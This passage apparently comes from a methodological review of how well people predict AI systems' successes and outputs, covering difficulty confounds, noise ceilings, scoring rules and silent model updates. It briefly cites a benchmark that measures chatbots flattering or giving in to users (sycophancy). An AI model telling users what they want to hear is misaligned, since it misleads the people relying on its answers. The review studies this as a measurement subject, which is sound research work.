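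GPT-4o was among the most advanced systems when He and colleagues ran their main experiment, but OpenAI has since released several successors. He and colleagues note that newer systems may come closer to what people on average expect, which would raise r even if people had learned nothing about the systems. They think ρ is more likely to persist. As long as people with different tastes are trying to predict the same system's answer, those who rely on their own tastes will disagree, so some of them will be wrong.

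## Predicting success, and the confound with human difficulty

Suppose Anna has to predict which of 100 maths problems a chatbot will solve. This is success prediction, so she doesn't have to predict the chatbot's answers. She has never used the chatbot, so she judges how hard each problem would be for people, then predicts success on the 50 easier problems and failure on the 50 harder ones. Her score depends on which chatbot the tester uses.

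| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Hard problems solved | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Anna's correct predictions | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Anna knows nothing about either chatbot. She predicts chatbot A's successes and failures well because it fails where people fail. She does no better than chance with chatbot B, but she isn't guessing, since she has a definite, false belief about it.

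Anna is relying on human difficulty, or how hard a task is for people, which researchers usually measure as the share of people who get the task wrong. He and colleagues found that people project their own choices onto a chatbot, and Anna is projecting what people find hard.

### ChatGPT and 414 school problems

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied a system that behaved like chatbot B. They recruited adults online to solve 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. Each problem received 41.5 answers on average. They measured a problem's difficulty by its share of wrong answers, which ranged from 0 to 92 per cent.

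They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 per cent, while people averaged 67 per cent. Its failures were practically unrelated to human difficulty, since it got roughly one problem in five wrong whether people found them easy or hard.

Next, 911 new participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Everyone tried each problem before giving an estimate, and participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other.

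| | Random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in estimate per point of difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |

The last row means that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who fail a problem, participants thought ChatGPT was 3.2 points less likely to solve it. The actual drop was close to zero. Participants therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average estimate was only two points too low. A tester who looked only at averages would have concluded that people understood ChatGPT very well.

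Estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as fast as those for a person as difficulty rose. Participants may have thought that human difficulty matters less to an AI, or that ChatGPT is good enough at maths to cope with most hard problems. To compare these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person. Their estimates for that person fell by 0.35 per point of difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from people treating ChatGPT as a very able human.

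Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this a bias. A typical user doesn't know which tasks resemble a system's training data, so what people find hard is a reasonable first guess at what the system will get wrong.

### What one easy mistake suggests

Projection also affects what people learn from watching a system. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that we judge other people by a single ability that affects their success on every task of a given kind. Suppose a tutor has a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80 and 10 per cent. The table shows what the tutor should conclude from a single answer.

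| The tutor sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance of solving another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Easy problem solved | 55% | 38% |
| Easy problem failed | 9% | 15% |
| Hard problem solved | 86% | 53% |
| Hard problem failed | 31% | 25% |

ChatGPT failed easy and hard TIMSS problems equally often, so we can't infer its ability on them the way we would infer a pupil's. For a pupil, failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

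In the second part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest problems. They then saw its answer to a different problem and gave a new estimate. For each point harder that problem was, a success raised their estimates by 0.164 points more and a failure lowered them by 0.076 points less.

The hard problems that ChatGPT solved were about 80 points harder than the easy ones it solved, so a success on a hard problem counted for about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The hard problems it failed were 68 points harder than the easy ones it failed, so a failure on an easy problem counted against it by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects were larger among participants who judged a random person (0.205 and 0.159).

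### Giving the AI all the work or none

If a single ability determines performance on every task, an AI that outperforms people on hard problems must also outperform them on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on using it for just one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

They tested a version of this with 117 participants. People solved 78 per cent of the "blue" problems and 23 per cent of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. For each of 60 problems, participants chose either a random person or the AI and saw whether their choice had solved it. They then chose who would do ten problems of each colour. Giving the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI does all 20.

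Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw it presented as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent assigned all the problems to the AI, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. The best arrangement was chosen by 55 per cent of the Morgan group and 73 per cent of the black-box group.

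Most people in both groups found the arrangement that full projection rules out, so they either projected only partly or stopped projecting when they saw evidence. The improvement from 55 to 73 per cent is less certain than the drop in full adoption, because an earlier sample of 309 people showed a similar drop but no improvement in how many people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they told the later sample that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level.

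A field study extended the idea from difficulty to similarity. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked. When it picks the wrong match, it gives a good answer to a different question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

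Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, then two useless ones. Half saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have, and the rest saw stranger but equally useless answers. The strange answers reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who saw strange answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Only 1.3 per cent (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent (about 15), respectively, went on to use it. The same chatbot made both kinds of mistake, so its quality can't explain the difference.

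### From one question to another

People also generalise by subject. A person who sees a system solve a physics problem may expect it to do well at maths but draw no conclusion about literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that this can make a better system less useful. Suppose one system can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first system may learn to give it only arithmetic, while users of the second may trust it with all three. If they ask about each equally often, a third of the second system's answers will be wrong.

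Vafa and colleagues studied such generalisations by asking people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and tracking the positions of players in a football match.

In a pilot survey, most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used those more often. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. Given one test pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did 81 per cent of the time. A predictor that used only whether the system had answered the first question correctly did so 60 per cent of the time.

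Vafa and colleagues then measured how well such beliefs fit eight real systems. Let y be 1 if the system answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's estimate that it will:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They average this over many questions and divide by the highest possible average to get a final score between 0 and 1. The weight α determines how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a person who uses the system only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α). This threshold is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99, which might suit medical advice.

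| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight systems at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

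The scores at the 50 per cent threshold are weak evidence of whether people can tell which questions a system will get right. Someone who gives every question the same 62 per cent chance of being answered correctly would score 0.57 for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38) and 0.50 for one that is right half the time. GPT-4's lead may therefore come mostly from answering more questions correctly.

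GPT-4's last place at 99 per cent needs another explanation, because the same person would score slightly higher for the better system there too (0.389 compared with 0.382). At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions the system gets wrong, so people's estimates for those questions must have been a little higher for GPT-4 than for the smaller systems. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

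The predictions behind these scores were not made by people. They came from BERT, which estimated people's beliefs from what survey participants had said about a hypothetical system, so any errors in those estimates affect the scores.

### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found weaker signs that people project their own difficulties onto an AI. In January 2023, 203 online participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

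A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimates for other people but barely changed their estimates for the AI.

The remaining participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who were equally accurate. They were also much more likely to expect an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others than to expect this of a person, although the real scores were about equally correlated across topics for both.

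Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing that treats a score as depending on a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. The estimates of other people best fitted a model in which participants used the difficulty they had experienced themselves and changed only the ability. For estimates of the AI, a model in which both ability and difficulty were independent of the participant's own fitted slightly better.

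This is consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux, who also found that difficulty affected people's predictions less for the AI than for a person. Their participants judged single problems, where a hard one stands out, while Kelly and colleagues asked about sets of 12. In both experiments people expected the AI to do well in general, which limits how much difficulty can affect their predictions.

### Do current systems fail where people do?

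ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and its failures on school maths don't show how today's systems behave. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It tested language models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to *advocaat*. Three people tried each puzzle. The table shows each system's percentage of correct answers, with puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

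| | Nobody solved it | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 43 | 47 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

In all four rows, the success rate rises with human success, so these systems fail more often on puzzles that people find harder. With maximum reasoning, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were on the 43 puzzles that no person solved, but it still solved nearly three-quarters of those puzzles. Someone who predicted success on every puzzle that at least two people solved, and failure on the rest, would be right 66 per cent of the time for GPT-4o but only 60 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning. Predicting success on every puzzle would be right 56 per cent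 of the time for GPT-4o and 89 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning.

Other recent results also show a partial match. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), seven systems answering questions about the European Union's AI Act tended to be less accurate on those that an annotator had rated as harder. But the systems also lost marks for writing "not necessarily" where the marking criteria required a clear "no", a tendency that a difficulty rating wouldn't reveal. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a moderate match on word puzzles, with large exceptions. For example, people found the word "loll" 83 per cent of the time, but the models found it only 2 per cent of the time.

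The match can look closer when researchers compare whole categories of task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven kinds of sentence by how hard they are to understand, and the rankings for people and for OpenAI's o4-mini had a correlation of 0.93. But this correlation covers only seven categories, each averaged over many sentences, so it is little help in predicting which particular sentence a system will misread. Averaging also doesn't guarantee a close match. *HUME* (2025) compares people with language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and reports a correlation of only 0.52.

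More reasoning may weaken the connection between what people find difficult and what models find difficult. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition maths problems whose difficulty for secondary-school students was known. They trained a simple predictor (a probe) to estimate from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity how hard the model would find each problem. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation between the probe's estimates and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. This evidence is indirect because the probe's estimates are not the model's actual results, and they also became less accurate as reasoning increased.

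A tester therefore can't assume that a system resembles chatbot A or chatbot B, because the same language model may be closer to one or the other depending on the task and how long it reasons.

### Separating difficulty from knowledge of the system

To control for difficulty, a tester has to measure it for every item, and three people per item are too few. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people have a one in four chance of all succeeding or all failing, which would make the puzzle look like one of the easiest or hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux had about 40 answers per item, which gives a standard error of at most about eight percentage points for the success rate. They also asked participants to solve the problems before predicting, which shows what each participant found hard.

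Language models are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that the models' estimates of what students find difficult match student data poorly, and that larger models' estimates tend to match one another rather than the student data.

The measure also has to fit the task. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines results from many studies of language models marking short answers. Across those studies, how much human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well the models would agree with them. Disagreement between markers may reflect a vague marking scheme, so it isn't the same as the share of people who get a question wrong.

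Once the tester knows how difficult each item is for people, they can separate difficulty from the system's success by choosing equal numbers of easy successes, easy failures, hard successes and hard failures. Suppose the tester chooses 25 problems of each kind for chatbot A. Anna still predicts from difficulty alone. Ben has used the chatbot and noticed some of the things it gets wrong.

| Problems (25 of each kind) | Anna's correct predictions | Ben's correct predictions |
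|---|---|---|
| Easy, solved | 25 | 20 |
| Easy, failed | 0 | 15 |
| Hard, solved | 0 | 15 |
| Hard, failed | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 70 |

Anna's score falls from 85 to 50 per cent. Ben scores 70 per cent, which shows that he knows something about the chatbot beyond how hard the problems are. But if his accuracy on each kind of problem were the same in the original set of 100, he would get 77 right, eight fewer than Anna. With chatbot B, the same rates would give Ben 70 correct predictions and Anna 50.

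Broad categories such as "easy" and "hard" can leave some of the confound in place, because the easy problems that a chatbot fails may be the hardest of the easy ones. A stricter test would match each problem the chatbot failed with one that it solved and that the same share of people got wrong.

If there are too few items to choose from, the tester can keep the original set and report accuracy separately for each band of difficulty. Each band then needs its own baseline. Anna correctly predicts chatbot A's results on 90 per cent of the easy problems and 80 per cent of the hard ones, but she would get the same scores by always predicting the more common result in each band.

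None of these controls shows whether Anna has good reason to go by difficulty. If she knew that chatbot A fails where people fail, she would know something about the system. To find out, the tester could show her some of each chatbot's results, then ask her to predict both chatbots on the same problems. Someone who has learned how they differ will go by difficulty for chatbot A but not for chatbot B.

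### When the system hardly ever fails

A test that crosses human difficulty with a system's success needs failures on both easy and hard items, and a very capable system rarely fails. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 22 of the 200 Dutch puzzles, and fewer than three of these were among the 57 that all three people had solved. At that rate, a tester would need about 530 equally easy puzzles to collect 25 such failures. Van Noord and Voors got only 222 puzzles they considered good enough from 97,707 Wikipedia pages.

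A plain set of items is no better. If a system solves 198 of 200 problems, a person who predicts every result correctly scores only one percentage point more than someone who always predicts success. The tester can look for harder problems, but participants may be unable to judge their difficulty, and the results will be weak evidence of how well people predict the system in ordinary use.

Yes-or-no predictions also hide some of what people know. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles that defeated all three people, so "success" is the better prediction even for those. A person who knows that the system fails more often on these puzzles will therefore give the same answers as someone who thinks it never fails. Asking for a percentage, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, can distinguish the two, because the first person can answer 73 and the second 100.

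## Scoring predictions of outputs that vary and have no fixed form

Checking whether p(x) equals f(x) works for the loan classifier because it has only two outputs and always gives the same answer to the same application. It doesn't work for a chatbot, whose replies can vary and have no fixed form. Suppose the bank also has a chatbot, and Anna has to predict its reply to a man who earns 52,000, owes 30,000 and asks whether he can get a loan. The chatbot might turn him down on one run and encourage him to apply on the next, so whether her prediction is right depends on the run. If she predicts that it will turn him down because of his debts, and it does so but also advises him to apply again in a year, she is right about only part of the reply.

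*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a case of such variation in a game of Twenty Questions meant to teach students about AI. The player asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Is it relatively small?", and it answered "yes". When the model answered again from exactly the same conversation, it gave the opposite answer. Because the model had not settled on an object, this changed which objects could fit the rest of the game.

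### The noise ceiling

If a system answers a question "yes" in 70 per cent of runs and "no" in the rest, the best single guess is "yes", which is right 70 per cent of the time. This limit is called the question's noise ceiling. Nobody can do better, however well they know the system, because nothing they can see determines the answer on the next run.

The noise ceiling for a whole test is the average, across its questions, of how often the system gives its most common answer. If the system always answers half of the questions the same way and splits 70–30 on the rest, the ceiling is (1 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 0.85. A person who scores 0.80 on this test is only 0.05 below the best possible score.

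The ceiling is higher than the rate at which two runs of the system give the same answer. On the 70–30 question, two runs both give "yes" or both give "no" 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The two figures are easy to confuse because researchers often report how many verdicts change when they repeat a test.

*FIGS* (2026) tests whether chatbots flatter or give in to users during long conversations. It ran each of 200 scenarios three times with each of three chatbots, and the pass/fail verdict differed between about a quarter of pairs of repeated runs. If every scenario were equally unstable, the more common verdict would occur in about 85 per cent of its runs. If half of the scenarios were equally likely to pass or fail and the rest never changed, the average would be 75 per cent. The noise ceiling for predicting single verdicts must therefore lie between roughly 75 and 85 per cent.

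The changes went in both directions, and each chatbot's overall failure rate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) stayed within three to five points across the repeats. A person could therefore predict that rate closely and still get many individual verdicts wrong.

### Asking for a probability

If Anna thinks the chance of a "yes" is 55 per cent and Ben thinks it is 99, both will guess "yes" and get the same score. A tester can tell them apart by asking for the probability itself and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. Two common ones are the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and the logarithmic score:

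Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the answer that occurred)

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the system says "yes" and 0 if it says "no". Lower is better for both. If the system really says "yes" with probability q, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The table gives the expected scores for the question with q = 0.7.

| Forecast for "yes" | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
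|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Someone who is certain of "yes" scores worse than someone who has no idea and says 50 per cent, even though "yes" is the best single guess. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for false certainty has no limit, so one wrong forecast of 100 per cent can ruin a participant's average. Testers can avoid this by capping forecasts at, say, 99 per cent.

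Some reasonable-looking scores are improper, meaning that participants can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe. One example is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y (1 or 0). A participant who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 0.7 but only 0.30 if they report 1, so participants who worked this out would claim to be certain.

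The formula also splits the error into two parts. Nobody can avoid the first, q × (1 − q), which is 0.21 here, because the outputs vary. The second, (p − q)², comes from not knowing the system. When the output is a number, the tester must also choose which feature of its distribution to reward. He and colleagues paid people for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice, so participants gained nothing by knowing how widely its choices varied.

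### How many runs a tester needs

The tester can't observe q directly and has to estimate it by running the same prompt n times and counting the answers. The standard error of the estimate is √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n). For the 70–30 question, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten runs and just under five with 100. Narrowing the 95 per cent interval to three points either side takes about 900 runs.

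A test with many questions can use fewer runs of each. If the tester compares forecasts with the share of "yes" answers in n runs, the unavoidable part of the average squared error shrinks from q × (1 − q) to q × (1 − q) ÷ n. With ten runs it falls from 0.21 to 0.021, and the tester can estimate and subtract the remainder.

Fewer runs are also enough if the tester only wants to know each prompt's usual answer and most prompts nearly always get the same one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examined whether language models refuse harmful requests consistently, reports that a single run put 7.6 per cent of prompts in the wrong category. It recommends at least three runs per prompt, or at least ten for decisions about deployment. Three runs gave 95 per cent agreement and ten gave 98 per cent. Three would be too few for a question that the system answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time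 and "no" 30 per cent, because most of the answers would be "no" in 22 per cent of tests. With 11 runs, that would still happen in 8 per cent of tests.

Too few runs also make the noise ceiling look too high. With one run per question, the system seems perfectly consistent. If the system gives one answer to a question 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, the most common answer in three runs makes up 79 per cent of them on average. A participant who has reached the real ceiling of 70 per cent therefore still seems to have something to learn.

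### Settings and silent updates

The correct forecast also depends on the settings the tester uses. One of them, temperature, controls how readily a language model picks less likely words. If the model picks "yes" or "no" directly, halving the temperature squares the odds between them, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9 and the chance of "yes" rises from 70 to 84 per cent. At a temperature of zero the model should always say "yes", but in practice some variation can remain. *The Instability of Safety* reports that verdicts flipped at an average rate of 7.8 per cent at temperature zero and 19.4 per cent at temperature one. Testers can't expect participants to forecast 70 per cent rather than 84 without showing them examples produced with the same settings.

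Ordinary chatbot users don't control these settings and may not notice when the provider changes the system. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs with identical prompts differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Ratings from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because he listed the actions in a new order each day.

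Changes by the providers had larger effects. Halfway through the month, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option. The average size of the service's ratings fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rated 8 or 14 per cent of the actions as zero, depending on the effort setting, on five days in the week before its successor came out. On other days it rated at most 2.5 per cent as zero. Nothing in the interface showed this change, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

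Developers who use a model through a provider's programming interface face the same problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 access points, based on hourly checks over more than four months. A person who had learned Mistral's typical outputs in the first half of September would have made worse predictions in October, even if they had forgotten nothing. Testers should therefore collect the system's outputs at about the same time as people's predictions, and repeat some prompts before and after to check for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes using "border inputs" for such checks, which are prompts on which even a tiny change to the model noticeably shifts the distribution of its outputs.

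### Four ways to predict free text

Repeating the prompt doesn't solve the problem of partial matches. A tester can ask for a prediction of free text in four ways, and people can score well on each for reasons other than understanding the system.

| Response | What it can wrongly reward | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the real output from among decoys | Recognising the system's style, or the topic | Decoys from the same system on the same topic |
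| Predict a coded property, such as refusal, length or stance | Knowing the base rate, or which requests are harmful | The baselines used for fixed outputs |
| Write the expected output and rate its similarity | Any text on the right topic | Similarity to the system's replies to other prompts |
| Make separate claims about the output | Vague claims that are nearly always true | Counting what the person left out |

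When people have to pick the real output from a set that includes decoys, their answers are easy to score, but the scores depend heavily on the decoys. If the decoys come from other chatbots, anyone who has read a few of the bank chatbot's replies may recognise the real one by its tone. If the decoys are the bank chatbot's replies to other customers, Anna can pick the real one because it mentions 30,000 in debts.

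Vasilyev's results suggest that both clues are strong. He tested whether software could find a chatbot's comments on a given presidential action by comparing them with other comments on the same action. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance is about 0.025, the software scored 0.92 to 0.95 on average when both sets of comments came from the same chatbot, and 0.80 to 0.84 when they came from different chatbots. Simple word overlap worked about as well as more sophisticated measures, so the software could match comments without modeling how a chatbot judges presidents.

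Better decoys would be the bank chatbot's replies to edited versions of the man's question, with his figures removed from every option. Anna would then have to know how the debts change the chatbot's reply. But if the chatbot encourages this man in 30 per cent of runs, an encouraging decoy may be a reply it would also give him.

Coding replies for the property being predicted turns free text into a fixed set of outputs, so the tester can use accuracy or a Brier score. But the coding can put similar replies in different categories. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), in which the models themselves made the predictions, sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges the first two and the last two. A reply that gives half of the requested help with a warning could fall into either merged category, so a predictor who expected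 exactly that reply might get no credit. The paper's requests also ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, so someone who knew only that chatbots refuse harmful requests would probably have predicted many of the outcomes.

A written prediction contains more detail but is much harder to score. Suppose the chatbot replies, "We cannot offer you a loan because your debts are above a third of your income," and Anna predicted, "We can offer you a loan because your debts are below a third of your income." The two sentences share 12 of their 16 distinct words, so a word-overlap score gives her 0.75, even though she predicted the opposite. Ben correctly predicted, "It will refuse him, as he owes too much," but scores zero because his sentence shares no words with the reply.

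A similarity score based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, would reflect that Ben's words are related to the reply. But the score can also be high merely because two texts are about the same subject. In Vasilyev's data, chatbots' comments on different political reforms were confused with one another more often using embeddings than using word overlap, perhaps because they all discussed growth, institutions and long-run costs.

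A language model can instead judge whether a prediction matches the output, but different judges may give different scores. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) had this problem when scoring forecasts of future research. One judge found a match among GPT-4.1's top five forecasts 75.6 per cent of the time, and another 82.2 per cent. For a different forecasting method, the rates were 54.5 and 29.6 per cent, though the second judge returned no usable verdict in 72 of 624 cases.

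Any similarity score needs two reference points. The tester can compare Anna's text with the chatbot's replies to other customers to see how high she scores just for writing like a bank. The tester can also compare two of the chatbot's replies to the same customer to see how much similarity is reasonable to expect.

A tester can give partial credit by splitting a prediction into separate claims and scoring the fraction that are true. If Anna makes five specific claims about the reply and three are true, she scores 0.6. But Ben can score 1 by predicting only that the reply will be polite and mention a loan. To distinguish vague predictions like Ben's from specific ones like Anna's, the tester can also count how many of the reply's claims each person predicted.

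### Checking explanations unit by unit

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used separate claims to extend Chen and colleagues' precision measure from yes/no answers to longer texts. Their two tasks were summarising news articles and giving suggestions to patients who had written to a Taiwanese health website.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo produced an output and an explanation for each input, then split the explanation into units. For example, one explanation of a summary had four units: what the main person decided or did, why it worked, what resulted from it, and overall figures. Next, it wrote three new inputs to which the explanation should apply and produced an output for each. Three students per task checked every unit against the new inputs and outputs.

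A new input counted only if it contained everything the explanation referred to. For those that did,

precision = (units found in the new output) ÷ (units in the explanation)

Medical explanations needed an extra step, because a symptom in the question leads to something different in the answer, such as a test. GPT-4 Turbo therefore sorted the units into patient details and suggestions. The students looked for the patient details in the new question and the suggestions in the new answer.

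The size of a unit affects the score. In an example that Limpijankit and colleagues gave to the language model, a summary announces the 20th season of an American soccer league and mentions how the league has changed, but omits the season's date and any current debates. One unit, "milestone event and its date", counts as missing because the summary gives no date, so precision is one out of three. If the event and the date were separate units, precision would be two out of four.

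| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the whole explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation before output | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after output | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, explanation before output | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation after output | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Average agreement between students (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
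| Average agreement between students and GPT-4 Turbo (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, Limpijankit and colleagues used it as the annotator in a larger comparison of three language models. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine. The gap between the tasks was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it explained first (0.93 and 0.48). There was no gap for Llama 3 when it explained afterwards (0.66 for both).

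Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations work better for tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than for tasks that depend on knowledge. They point out that a small addition to a medical question can rightly change the advice. A patient with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if he mentions a new caffeine supplement, he might be told to stop taking it.

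The gap may also come from the instructions. Limpijankit and colleagues told the models to keep explanations of summaries abstract and not to reveal details of the article, while medical explanations named particular symptoms and treatments. Almost any news summary mentions a key event, but few medical answers recommend a bacterial culture. Looking for units from one article's explanation in summaries of unrelated articles would show how much of the 0.81 or 0.89 comes from such generic units, but they report no such comparison. They did find that precision rose to 1.00 when the model could see the explanation while writing the new output. This shows that the measure can detect an output that follows an explanation, but not that a high score requires a specific explanation.

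The measure also doesn't penalize surprises, so an output that contains all the expected units and ten surprising ones gets full marks. The students compared units with finished texts rather than predicting anything, on the assumption that a reader of the explanation would have expected every unit to appear. Precision here therefore measures how well a model's explanation fits its later outputs, and people's actual predictions could be better or worse.

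### People's forecasts of a chatbot's character

Researchers seem to have rarely tested whether people can predict the properties of a language model's free text or how its outputs vary. The benchmark ALMANACS scores predictions of how likely a model is to answer "yes", but the predictors are language models. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports three user studies of how well people understand sets of outputs they can already see, rather than how well they predict them. A graph that merged overlapping texts helped participants compare how diverse two sets were, while a plain list was better for finding more specific differences.

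The closest example is *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Its 246 participants read a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role, and predicted its character on six scales, such as one from sycophantic to honest. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Karny and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average of the six squared errors.

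For a chatbot set up as a helpful assistant, the average error was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after it. For one that would play any character the user proposed, the error rose from 0.63 to 0.71. These errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing zero for every trait would have produced a smaller average error than the participants' if the chatbot's real scores were typically within about 0.6 of zero.

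In a second session, some participants could see a chart of the chatbot's trait scores while making their forecasts, and their errors were smaller by about half a standard deviation. This is leakage, because the chart showed the same scores they were trying to predict. Karny and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

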